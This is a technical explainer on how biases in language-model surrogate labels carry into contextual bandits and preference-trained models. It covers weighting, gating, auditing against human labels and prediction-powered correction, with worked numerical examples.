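### Options that the bandit never tries

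The vaccine survey is an easy case for correction because each answer reveals which of the two vaccines a person preferred, regardless of which one the bandit picked. Each answer therefore provides evidence about every attribute on which the two differ. Most bandits learn only about the option they show, so a donor's response to a formal email doesn't reveal how they would have responded to the personal one.

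Overestimates are therefore easier to correct than underestimates. If the surrogate overrates the personal email, the bandit sends it and the real responses lower the estimate. But if the surrogate underrates it, the bandit may never send it, and so never get the responses that would correct the estimate.

Suppose a surrogate has supplied 10,000 labels for each of two emails, and expects 50% of donors to respond to the formal one and 45% to the personal one, while the real rates are 50% and 55%. With α = 10, LinUCB gives the personal email a bonus of 0.10 and a score of 0.55, which doesn't change while nobody receives that email. The formal email's score starts at 0.60 and falls as its bonus shrinks, reaching 0.55 after about 30,000 real donors. With α = 2.4, the personal email's score is 0.474, which is below the formal email's true rate, so LinUCB will probably never send the better email.

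This is worse than the example in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 paper on warm starts, where bad data kept the algorithm from choosing the better option for about 22,000 rounds. That algorithm's bonus for a neglected option grows slowly with time, while LinUCB's stays fixed until the bandit tries the option.

Thompson sampling, the method in the webtoon test, explores by random draws, so a comment with a low estimate still gets some chances, though they can be rare. Lee and colleagues told GPT-4.1 in their prompt that typical comments should score 10–30%, but readers clicked on fewer than 2% of the comments they saw. If one comment scores 30% and another 5%, and readers click on each 1.8% of the time, the first needs roughly 190 appearances within a week before its average estimate falls to the level of the second's. Few comments appear that often.

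In the control condition, every new comment started with an average estimate of 50%, so the bandit soon tried it. This is probably why the bandit showed more distinct comments there than with either of GPT-4.1's priors. Lee and colleagues caution that the priors can affect which comments appear "in a self-reinforcing way".

### When learners train their successors

A bias can also grow if a learner's output becomes training data for the next learner. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image classifiers, each on labels from the one before. The models were small and the work is now dated, but the set-up is close to training on a surrogate's labels, because the kind of image stayed the same and only the labels changed. On two sets of digit images, with colour standing in for group membership, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations, and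 the classifiers treated the two groups less equally.

Each classifier learned its predecessor's mistakes as if they were correct labels. An evaluator who used the same labels would have missed the decline, because each classifier looked nearly 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair when scored against its predecessor. In other experiments, image generators also learned from their predecessors' pictures, and the minority group in a set of celebrity faces eventually made up 0% of the generated images.

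Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the decline considerably. But Wyllie and colleagues also simulated what happens if people leave a service that works badly for them, and their group therefore supplies less of the real data. A bandit could have the same problem if older donors stop opening emails that don't suit them, because it would get fewer of the answers it needs to correct its estimates for them.

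*Data Feedback Loops*, a 2023 paper by Taori and Hashimoto, found that the growth of a bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data. If 60% of donors choose the personal email and a surrogate also picks it 60% of the time, a learner trained on the surrogate's choices gets the right share. If the surrogate always picks the more likely option, the personal email is preferred in 100% of the learner's training labels.

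Results from newer work with language models are less regular. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on human-written biographies. They then had it continue the openings of those biographies, trained it further on its continuations, and repeated this for five rounds. They measured bias with an index of the difference between how often the model recognised men's and women's professions. The index rose from 13.2 to 19.4, while the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 42% to 32%.

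Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual measures show any damage. The first round supports this, since the index rose to 15.8 while the MMLU score hardly changed. They also cite perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which improved throughout. However, they computed it on each round's own training text, so it may have improved only because the synthetic text became more predictable.

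When the model instead wrote new biographies from a few examples, the index rose to 18.8 after two rounds but returned to 13.5 by the fifth, as the model became worse at recognising professions in general. Restarting from an earlier version of the model in each round did not prevent the increase, and the index ended at about 18 or 19 with either writing method. These results come from one small model and one dataset, and the model wrote text rather than supplying preference labels.

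### Giving the surrogate's labels less weight

The simplest remedy for a bandit is to count each synthetic label as less than one real observation. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, give a rough formula for the effect. If m synthetic labels have weight w and a systematic error b, then after n real observations the remaining error is about

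m·w·b / (n + m·w)

With w = 0.1, 10,000 synthetic labels count as 1,000. After 1,000 real choices, half of the error remains, compared with 91% at full weight. But the bandit also makes less use of whatever the surrogate got right.

Pershin and colleagues suggest a weight for each label that is proportional to 1/(σ² + b²), where σ² is the random variation in the surrogate's predictions. This formula leaves out the number of labels, although random variation averages out as labels accumulate and b does not. For a simple average, one can work out the best total weight. However many synthetic labels there are, together they should count for no more than

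(variance of a human response) / b²

human observations. A yes-or-no response with a rate near 50% has a variance of 0.25. A surrogate that is off by 5 percentage points is then worth at most 100 human answers, and one that is off by 10 points is worth at most 25. Counting 10,000 synthetic labels at full weight makes sense only if the surrogate is within half a point of the truth. The difficulty is that nobody knows b before collecting human answers.

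### Fading the surrogate out

Pershin and colleagues don't pre-train their bandit. After each round, a language model predicts the rewards of the options that the bandit did not show, and the bandit adds these predictions to its data. For an option a with features x and predicted reward r̂, the update is

A_a ← A_a + w·xxᵀ and b_a ← b_a + w·r̂·x

This is LinUCB's ordinary update multiplied by w, with a separate A and b for each option. Real observations have a weight of 1.

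If the weight w on each prediction is constant, the surrogate's influence never fades for options that the bandit rarely shows. Suppose w is 0.1 and an option appears in 1% of rounds. Every 100 rounds then add one real observation and 99 predictions, which together count as 9.9 observations. Predictions therefore make up about 91% of the estimate's weight, however long the bandit runs. They also shrink the exploration bonus, which makes the bandit less likely to show the option and collect real feedback on it.

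Letting w decline over time helps. With the schedule w = λe^(−t/τ), where t is the round, the predictions for one option count for at most about λτ observations in total, or 10 if λ is 0.1 and τ is 100. With the slower schedule w = λτ/(t + τ) and the same values, the total keeps growing and reaches about 46 after 10,000 rounds. Pershin and colleagues describe decay over time as a safeguard that works regardless of the model's quality, but they leave a formal analysis of regret to future work.

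These schedules reduce the weight of new predictions but leave the old ones in A and b. To phase those out, a developer who pre-trains a bandit on synthetic choices would have to store the synthetic and real totals separately and gradually shrink the synthetic ones. Shrinking them would also restore the bonus for options without real data, so the bandit would eventually try them.

### Tying the weight to prediction error

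A schedule based on time alone treats a good surrogate and a bad one alike. Pershin and colleagues therefore also tested *gating*, which lowers the weight when the surrogate predicts badly. Before each reward comes in, the language model predicts it for the option that the bandit has picked. The squared error e updates a running average E, which sets the weight:

E ← 0.95·E + 0.05·e and w = 0.3 × exp(−10·E)

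The experiment used MIND, a dataset of news articles and clicks, with GPT-4o-mini as the surrogate and five articles to choose from in each round. With the generic prompt, GPT-4o-mini had to estimate the reward an unshown option would have produced. With the task-specific prompt, it was given the user's reading history and had to estimate how likely the user was to click each article.

| Set-up | Regret after 100 rounds |
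|---|---|
| No language model | 32 |
| Generic prompt, constant weight of 0.1 | 35 |
| Task-specific prompt, constant weight of 0.1 | 26 |
| Task-specific prompt, gated weight | 33 |

Pershin and colleagues conclude that the prompt matters more than the weighting, but each figure comes from a single run. Users clicked one of the five articles in about 38% of rounds, so picking at random would match about 8 clicks per 100 rounds and miss 30. Three of the four results are slightly worse than random picking, and the best is only a few clicks better.

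The paper attributes gating's poor result to the silencing of a useful surrogate, whose weight it says fell below 0.02 by round 100. But it also reports that the error E settled between 0.05 and 0.08, which gives a weight of 0.13 to 0.18 under its formula. The gated surrogate would then have had more influence than the one with a constant weight of 0.1. Either the reported errors are wrong or something else lowered the weight, so the experiment doesn't settle whether gating helps.

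An error of that size isn't a sign of good predictions either. Readers clicked one of the five articles in 38% of rounds, so the average article had a 7.6% chance of a click. A model that predicted 7.6% for every article would have an average squared error of 0.07 while using no information about what a particular reader likes.

Pershin and colleagues' other test was a bandit that decides whether to eat mushrooms, with a large penalty for eating poisonous ones. The language model raised regret from 265 to 295, and to 365 when the prompt included descriptions of the mushrooms. Gating might have helped, but they didn't try it on this task, and they left a task-specific prompt to later work.

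Even if gating works on average, it can miss an error that affects a small group. Suppose the squared error is 0.05 for 90% of users and 0.25 for the other 10%. The overall average is 0.07, which gives a weight of 0.15. The weight for the small group alone would be 0.025, so the surrogate has six times as much influence on that group as its errors there justify. The running average mostly reflects the last 20 or so rounds, which would include about two people from the group. A separate average for each group would fix this but take much longer to become reliable.

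The gate also shares a limitation with the bandit, because it measures errors only on options that the bandit picks. If the surrogate wrongly rates an option so low that the bandit never shows it, that error never enters E.

### Letting real feedback choose the weight

The safeguard that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019 addresses part of this problem. Their algorithm, ARRoW-CB, trains several candidate policies, meaning rules for picking an option. Each candidate minimises

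λ × (cost on real feedback) + (1 − λ) × (cost on warm-start data)

with a different value of λ. At λ = 1 the candidate ignores the warm-start data, and at λ = 0 it ignores the real feedback. After each round, the algorithm estimates how well each candidate would have done with real users so far and uses the best λ for the next pick.

The algorithm can compare candidates that would have picked different options only if every option has some chance of being picked. It therefore picks at random in a small share ε of rounds. It also divides each observed loss by the probability of that pick. If an email had a 1 in 50 chance of being sent, its result counts 50 times, to make up for the rounds in which it wasn't sent.

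Zhang and colleagues prove that, as long as λ = 1 is among the candidates, ARRoW-CB does at most slightly worse than an algorithm that learns from real feedback alone, however misleading the warm-start data is. They tested it on 524 classification datasets with various kinds of false labels. When all the warm-start labels were wrong, ARRoW-CB did slightly worse than learning from real feedback alone, and raising ε from 0.0125 to 0.1 narrowed the gap. It did better than all the alternatives when a quarter of the labels defaulted to the most common answer, much like labels from a surrogate that gives the majority's answer.

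None of these labels came from a language model, and there were between 3 and 184 real examples for every warm-start example. With a surrogate, the surrogate's labels usually outnumber the real ones, at least early on. The guarantee also covers only total regret, so if the surrogate is right for 90% of users and wrong for the rest, the algorithm may choose a λ that suits the majority.

Random picks give little evidence about small groups. With ε = 0.0125 and four emails, each email goes at random to about 31 of 10,000 donors. About three of those 31 belong to a group that makes up a tenth of all donors, far too few to tell a response rate of 5% from one of 10%. Raising ε to 0.1 gives about 25 donors from that group for each email, but then one donor in ten gets an email picked at random.

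### Language models trained once on fixed labels

A language model trained on a fixed set of AI labels has no such correction. Millions of people may use it, but their reactions don't change its parameters until developers train it again, so n stays at zero in the formula for the surrogate's share.

A later round of training on human feedback can reduce the bias but may not remove all of its effects. In an earlier example, an answer was 0.05 points worse when written as a list, and the surrogate gave lists an undeserved bonus of 0.1. With β at 0.05, AI feedback raises the share of lists from 10% to 23%. If developers then train the model on accurate human rewards, with a penalty that keeps it close to the AI-trained version, this round multiplies the odds of a list by 0.37 and brings the share back to 10%. If they had used human rewards from the start, one round would have lowered the share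 to 4%.

This assumes that the human labels include enough comparisons between lists and plain text. If they don't, the second reward model may have no clear preference between the two, and the share of lists stays near 23%. The AI labels also remain available for other projects, and a new model trained on them starts with the same bias unless someone corrects the labels first.

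## How can inherited bias be detected against human data?

Before correcting a surrogate's labels, a developer has to know how they differ from people's choices. This requires human labels on the same pairs, so that the developer can measure how often the surrogate disagrees with people and in which direction. The developer makes this comparison for the surrogate before any training, then repeats it for the trained learner.

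### Collecting the human labels

The auditor randomly samples pairs from those the surrogate will label and people from the target population. These people choose without seeing the surrogate's answers, which can sway them. If the surrogate simulates individuals, as in the vaccine experiment, it should simulate the survey respondents, so that both labels refer to the same person and pair.

An auditor who collects human labels only for the pairs where the surrogate has the lowest confidence will miss any mistake it makes with high confidence. Choosing pairs this way can still be an efficient way to repair doubtful labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) included it among 21 ways of using human labels to protect research from a language model's mistakes.

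Baumann and colleagues also dropped texts on which the human annotators disagreed, to get a clean standard for tasks such as recognising hate speech. An audit of preferences should keep the pairs on which people disagree. People often disagree about emails or chatbot answers because they want different things, so dropping those pairs would remove much of the evidence about minorities. The audit should also have three people label at least some of the pairs, to show how often people agree with one another.

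Existing datasets can save some of this work. PRISM, for example, records its participants' backgrounds. DICES-350 has safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 123 people, with each person's age group, education, gender and race. AlpacaEval includes 648 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. But the raters may differ from the target population, and many datasets lack the necessary details. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human annotators on 20 datasets, seven of which don't identify the annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that well-known datasets may also be part of a surrogate's training data. The surrogate would then agree with those labels more often than with people's choices on new pairs.

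### What an agreement rate leaves out

Suppose people choose the longer answer in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and the surrogate agrees with them on 800. If the 200 disagreements are random, the surrogate chooses the longer answer in about 100 of them, and so in about half of all pairs, as people do. If it chooses the longer answer in 190 of the disagreements, it does so in 68% of all pairs. The agreement rate is 80% in both cases.

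An auditor can detect a strong lean in a small sample by counting the disagreements in each direction. With 20 disagreements among 100 pairs, a split of 19 to 1 would almost never happen by chance, but a split of 14 to 6 easily could (p = 0.12).

An agreement rate also needs a benchmark, because people don't always agree with one another. If one option in every pair is more popular and each person picks it 75% of the time, two people agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²). Suppose a surrogate picks the popular option in 90% of pairs, and in the other 10% always picks a less popular but more flattering answer. It agrees with a person on 70% of pairs (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). This exceeds the human benchmark because the surrogate chooses more consistently than people do, even though all its departures from the popular choice favour flattery.

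Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They had 18 language models redo 37 labelling tasks from the social sciences, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The average rate of wrong conclusions, judged against human labels, ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. In one task, some set-ups scored 93% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

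These rates include both false positives and real effects that the models' labels missed or reversed, and wrong conclusions were most common for results close to the threshold of significance. The models, which include GPT-4o, are also old. But for several models and tasks, the labels led to more wrong conclusions than labels with the same F1 score but random errors. This suggests that the labeling errors were systematic. If 7% of labels are wrong and most of those concern a single group, the errors can make groups appear to differ when they don't.

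Tasks on which human annotators agreed closely were no safer than others, so an auditor needs to compare the model's labels with human labels even when a task looks clear-cut. Results could also easily be manipulated through the choice of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. An auditor should therefore choose a model version and a prompt first, then test them on human labels that were not used to choose them.

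### Can the surrogate replace an annotator?

Calderon and colleagues propose a formal test for this, which needs at least three annotators and 50–100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the language model or the omitted annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. It then compares the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the omitted annotator with the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. The model beats that annotator if its share is significantly larger than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

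In MT-Bench, one of the ten datasets, experts compare two chatbot conversations, a task close to preference labelling. None of the six models passed the test on this dataset in the main experiment. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time, so GPT-4o would have looked like a fair replacement for an expert on raw agreement alone. The dataset had only 120 items, with about two experts for each, so a decent model could also have failed for lack of data.

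This test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is rare in large preference datasets. Omar and colleagues removed that requirement. For each item, their test draws three human labels, replaces one with the model's label and measures how agreement changes. It repeats this many times with randomly resampled items. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. A model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

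With the best prompt for each model, 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed the test. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed on 16 of 20 datasets, and two versions of GPT-5.6. The test often needed only about 100 items. On a set of images with known correct labels, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

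Preferences are harder to test because people agree so little about them. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.28 for a dataset of chatbot answers, 0.12 for generated images and 0.01 for synthetic voices. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass the test once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

Even then, a surrogate with a consistent bias can pass. In the flattery example, alpha among people is 0.25 if both options are equally likely to be the popular one. Replacing one person in three with the surrogate raises it to 0.35, so with enough pairs the surrogate passes easily. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge by their measure always gives the majority's answer, so a surrogate that ignored the minority in every pair would get a perfect score.

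Both tests measure whether one more label from the model is as good as one more label from a person, but a developer who uses the model as a surrogate gets all the labels from it. Any bias in the model can therefore affect every label, while one annotator's bias affects only the share of the data that person labeled.

Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group. On DICES-350, four models passed when the raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. The failures were narrow and there were only 22 Latinx raters, so this is weak evidence about Latinx people in general. It does show that a model can pass when raters are pooled and still fail within a group.

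They also offer a stricter version that fails a model whose labels are too uniform, which would help catch a surrogate that reduces the variety within a group. This version needs far more data. In simulations with 300 items, it passed only 52% of the models that were exactly as noisy as the people.

### Regressing the difference between the labels

A replacement test gives only a yes-or-no answer. To find out what the surrogate gets wrong, the auditor can regress the difference between its labels and the human labels on the features of the options.

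For each pair, let h be 1 if the person chose option A and 0 if they chose B, and let s be the same for the surrogate. The difference d = s − h is 1 when only the surrogate chose A, −1 when only the person did, and 0 when they agreed. Let x hold the differences between A and B in length, format, price or any other feature. In a linear model,

average h = ½ + θ_human · x

average s = ½ + θ_surrogate · x

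and subtracting the first line from the second gives

average d = (θ_surrogate − θ_human) · x = Δ · x

The coefficients from an ordinary regression of d on x therefore estimate Δ, the systematic shift. Regressing s and h on x separately and subtracting the coefficients would give the same estimates, but using d makes the margins of error easier to get right, because both labels concern the same pair. People's random slips average out, and a constant term in the regression absorbs any tendency to pick whichever option comes first.

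Suppose 600 donors each choose between a personal email and a formal one, and the surrogate answers for the same 600 donors:

| | Same choice | Donor personal, surrogate formal | Donor formal, surrogate personal | Shift towards personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger donors (480) | 336 | 72 | 72 | 0 ± 5 points |
| Older donors (120) | 84 | 30 | 6 | −20 ± 9 points |
| All donors (600) | 420 | 102 | 78 | −4 ± 4 points |

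The surrogate agrees with 70% of younger donors and 70% of older ones, so comparing agreement rates by age doesn't reveal a problem. The shift across all donors is small enough to be due to chance. Among older donors, however, the surrogate chose the formal email 30 times when the donor preferred the other one, and made the opposite mistake only 6 times.

In the regression, "personal" is +1 when option A is the personal email and −1 when option B is. The coefficient on "personal" is 0, and the coefficient on its product with "older" is −0.20. With a single feature, the table is enough. If the emails also differ in length and in the amount they request, regression can estimate all the shifts at once, as long as the features don't always occur together. Conjoint surveys ensure this by varying the features at random.

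Random reversals also produce a Δ, but they shrink all the weights by the same proportion. If one answer in five is reversed, each coefficient in Δ is −40% of the human weight. A shift in only one or two weights, or a shift large enough to change a weight's sign, is a real difference in preferences.

Bayley and colleagues came close to such an audit when they estimated B₀ from surrogate and human weights. B₀ is a single number, so it doesn't show which attributes the surrogates misjudged, though the weights would. Bayley and colleagues suggest developing a quick statistical check for harmful priors and urge developers to audit synthetic data for fairness as well as regret.

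The linear model is an approximation, because under the Bradley–Terry formula the effect of a bonus depends on the option's starting share. A bonus of half a point raises a 50% share to 62%, but a 95% share to only 97%. An auditor who wants the shift in scores can fit a logistic regression to each set of labels and subtract one set of weights from the other. However, noisier labels give smaller logistic weights, so comparing the ratios between weights is safer, such as the value of a year of protection relative to ten points of efficacy.

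### How many labels does it take?

If the surrogate agrees with people on a share a of n pairs, the 95% margin of error for the agreement rate is 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). For the shift on a feature like "personal", it is at most about 1.96 × √((1 − a)/n). At 70% agreement, this gives:

| Labels per group | Margin for agreement | Margin for a shift | Labels for eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points | ±10.7 points | 800 |
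| 400 | ±4.5 points | ±5.4 points | 3,200 |
| 900 | ±3.0 points | ±3.6 points | 7,200 |

A hundred labels are enough to detect a shift of 20 points but probably not one of 5. A 3-point margin of error for each of eight equally represented groups takes 7,200 labels, or 900 per group. If a group makes up only 5% of the population, a random sample would need about 18,000 labels to include 900 from that group, so it is cheaper to recruit more people from small groups and reweight them in the overall figures.

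Several labels from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. If everyone labels five pairs and each person's answers have a correlation of 0.1, then 900 labels carry about as much information as 640 independent ones. In DICES-350, an extreme case, all 7,700 ratings from Latinx raters came from only 22 people.

Testing many features in many groups creates false alarms. Twenty features and eight groups give 160 coefficients, of which about eight would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the surrogate had no bias. To limit false alarms, the auditor can choose in advance a few suspected biases to test, or explore one half of the data and test the findings on the other half.

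A small human sample is still worth having. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human labels alone produced false positives about 10% of the time, while adding the model's labels without correction raised the rate to 30–40%. However, a sample of 100 misses many real effects.

### Finding features that nobody listed

A regression can only detect shifts in the features the auditor includes. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derives candidate features from the labels themselves. A language model reads a pair of texts, is told which one was preferred, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset, and the method keeps those that predict more labels correctly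 than incorrectly and are relevant to at least 10% of the pairs.

To check that the method could find unusual preferences, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the human choices in a sample from AlpacaEval. GPT-4o derived principles from 65 reversed pairs and used them to predict the labels of 65 new ones. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 27% when it simply chose the answer it rated best.

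An auditor could run the method separately on the human labels and the surrogate's labels, then compare the two lists of principles. The auditor could also run it on only the pairs where the two sets of labels disagree, treating the surrogate's choice as the winner. Either way, the principles still need testing, because very different principles can explain the same labels.

The method is probably better at finding leanings than blind spots. If people care about something that language models tend to overlook, the model that proposes the principles may overlook it too. A model may also fail to apply a principle that goes against its own preferences. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance when Findeis and colleagues gave it GPT-4o's principles for the reversed labels. It would help to also ask the human participants to explain some of their choices, since their reasons don't depend on a language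 model.

### Auditing the trained learner

Training can shrink or enlarge a bias. One reward model trained on GPT-4's labels strongly preferred bold text, but the chatbot Zephyr, also trained on GPT-4's labels, did not. The auditor therefore repeats the regression on new pairs, using the learner's choices instead of the surrogate's. To attribute a shift to the surrogate's labels, the auditor also needs a second learner trained the same way but on human labels, since Wu's reward model developed a preference for length even when trained on random labels.

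Matched pairs that differ in one feature, like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, can separate features that usually occur together, such as length and detail. People and the learner each choose between the two versions. If people choose the version with bold text 60% of the time and a reward model chooses it 90% of the time, the model's excess preference for bold text is 30 percentage points. With human choices on 100 pairs, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

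An auditor can measure a reward model's bias more precisely from its scores than from its choices. Detecting an undeserved bonus of 0.1 for lists takes about 1,500 comparisons from choices alone. If the auditor instead averages the score differences, and these typically vary by 0.5 from pair to pair, 400 matched pairs are enough to estimate the bonus to within 0.05. The reward model can easily score thousands of pairs, so the human data limit the precision of the comparison.

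Researchers can inspect the internal activity of some reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a network that separates this activity into many features. GPT-4o reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a description. One feature responds to structured content about calculation or programming, and another to ethical matters such as privacy. The researchers then sort the features by whether they match or conflict with human preferences. This could uncover a bias that nobody had thought to test for, but GPT-4o's descriptions may be wrong, so researchers still need to test any suspicious feature with matched pairs.

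A linear bandit is easier to inspect because its preferences are a list of weights. Before launch, the auditor can compare these with weights fitted to human answers, including the weights on products of personal traits and attributes, which store any bias about one group. The auditor can then run the bandit on the human answers and count its mistakes for each group to see whether the differences in weights affect its picks.

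After launch, the bandit's own data are a poor basis for an audit, because it collects little feedback on options that the surrogate underrated. A *randomised arm* solves this by giving some randomly chosen users a bandit that doesn't use the surrogate. The control condition at NAVER WEBTOON worked this way. Lee, Kang and colleagues found that clicks in this condition tended to rise with GPT-4.1's gender-specific scores, but were only weakly related to its score for general appeal and had no clear relationship with its content-based score.

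Such an arm needs a lot of traffic when clicks are rare. If readers click on 1.8% of comments, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative drop within one group requires about 86,000 displayed comments in each arm. A large platform can reach that number for eight groups of readers, but a charity with a few thousand donors can't and would have to rely on surveys.

### When the human labels come from a language model

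An annotator who is paid per answer can paste both options into a chatbot and copy its choice. This undermines the audit, because the supposedly human labels then contain the biases the auditor is looking for.

Suppose a share q of the human labels are copied from a model with the same preferences as the surrogate. The regression then estimates the shift as (1 − q)Δ instead of Δ. If 30% of the labels are copied, a real shift of 20 points looks like 14. Copying also raises the measured agreement between the surrogate and people. With the same 30% copied, a surrogate that agrees with people 70% of the time would appear to agree 79% of the time if the copied labels always matched its own. Annotators who use the same chatbot also agree more with one another, which makes the human labels look more reliable than they are.

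Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. When they simulated people and models that tended towards the same wrong answer, the test still rarely passed a model that was noisier than the people. But the simulated people were usually right and made their mistakes independently, whereas annotators who copy from one chatbot all make the same mistake on the same pair.

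An auditor can collect some of the labels in person, from people without access to a chatbot, and compare the rest with them. If the surrogate's shift is 20 points against the in-person labels and 14 points against online labels from similar people, copying from a chatbot is a plausible reason for the gap. The comparison needs a fair number of labels, since with 400 in each set and 70% agreement, the difference between the two shifts has a margin of error of nearly 8 points. Very fast answers, or the same polished phrasing in several people's explanations, are easier to check for but are weaker evidence of copying.

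People who read a lot of chatbot text may come to like its style. A surrogate that shares this taste then represents their own preferences correctly. It could still look biased when compared with human labels collected a few years ago, before people's preferences changed.

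## How can a small human sample correct the labels?

The human labels from an audit can also correct the surrogate's labels, and the simplest way is to subtract its average error. Suppose a surrogate compares two kinds of email, A and B, and prefers A in 62% of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, people choose too. There the surrogate prefers A in 60% of pairs and people prefer it in 52%, so the surrogate favours A by 8 points too much. The corrected estimate is

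62% − (60% − 52%) = 54%

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name. Survey statisticians already used the formula for averages, and the paper extended it to medians, regression weights and other quantities, with confidence intervals that stay valid however poor the predictions are.

### Why the human sample sets the limit

The variance of the corrected estimate has two parts:

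σₛ²/N + σ_d²/n

The variance of the corrected estimate is the sum of two parts. The first is the variance of the surrogate's labels divided by their number, here 10,000. The second is the variance of the difference between the surrogate's choice and the person's, divided by the number of pairs that both labeled, here 400. If the surrogate and the person agree on 80% of those pairs, the first part alone gives a margin of error of about 1 point, the second alone gives 4.3, and together they give 4.4. Increasing the surrogate labels to a million would lower the combined margin only to 4.3, while doubling the human sample to 800 would lower it to 3.2.

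The 400 human labels by themselves give an estimate of 52%, with a margin of 4.9 points, so the 10,000 surrogate labels have bought half a point of precision. At 70% agreement they do harm, because the corrected estimate has a margin of 5.4 points. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the surrogate a weight λ:

λ × 62% + (52% − λ × 60%)

With λ = 0 the surrogate has no influence, and λ = 1 is the full correction. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased. The best λ depends on how closely the surrogate's choices follow people's:

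| Agreement on the 400 pairs | Human labels only | Full correction | Best λ | Human labels that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | ±4.9 points | ±5.4 points | ±4.5 points (λ = 0.39) | about 470 |
| 80% | ±4.9 points | ±4.4 points | ±3.9 points (λ = 0.59) | about 620 |
| 90% | ±4.9 points | ±3.1 points | ±3.0 points (λ = 0.79) | about 1,080 |

For preferences, the savings are usually at the lower end because people disagree with one another. If people and the surrogate each choose A about half the time and agree on a share a of pairs, the surrogate can replace at most (2a − 1)² of the human labels. Replacing half of them requires 85% agreement. If each person picks the more popular option 75% of the time, no surrogate can agree with individuals more than 75% of the time, so it can replace at most a quarter of the labels.

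Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a related limit for judges that are weaker than the model they evaluate. Suppose a new chatbot really wins 85% of its comparisons and the judge gives the right verdict in 80%. Because the judge is right less often than the chatbot wins, an unbiased correction can at most double the value of the human labels. This limit doesn't apply to the email example, because 80% agreement is well above A's share of 52%. In their tests with yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Those models are old now, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used. It assumes that judging is about as hard as the task, so the gain could be larger when judging is easier.

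Another approach uses the surrogate's error rates to correct the labels. In the example with 80% agreement, the surrogate picks A in 88.5% of the pairs where people pick A and 29.2% of the pairs where they pick B. At those rates, the surrogate would pick A in the observed 62% of pairs if people picked it in about 55%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into its estimates. The human sample limits precision here too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that once the judge has labelled enough cases, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the finite set used to measure its errors.

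All of these methods need human labels that the developer hasn't used to choose the surrogate's prompt. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that reusing training data this way makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

The same subtraction works for a bandit's weights. If the surrogate ignores how long a vaccine's protection lasts, its weight on duration is 0 in both samples. If people's weight is 0.2, the corrected weight is 0 − (0 − 0.2) = 0.2. The bandit's uncertainty about this weight should reflect the few hundred human answers used to estimate the correction. If the bandit keeps the data matrix from 10,000 synthetic choices, its uncertainty will be too low because that matrix doesn't account for the sampling error in the correction.

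### Correcting the loss of a language model

A language model has too many parameters to correct one by one. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) therefore correct the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Their first method, debiased DPO (DDPO), modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Ordinary DPO relies on the formula for the optimum of reinforcement learning, in which the trained model's probabilities are the starting model's multiplied by exp(reward/β). Read backwards, the formula gives the reward that a model's probabilities imply. The implied lead of answer A over answer B is

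m = β × [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

The loss for a pair is log(1 + e^(−m)) if the label favours A and log(1 + e^m) if it favours B. Training therefore raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one.

DDPO subtracts an estimate of the surrogate's effect on this loss:

DDPO loss = average loss on the AI labels − average of w × (loss on the AI label − loss on the human label)

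The second average covers only pairs that have both labels. The weight w is 1 if the answers in those pairs come from the same source as the rest.

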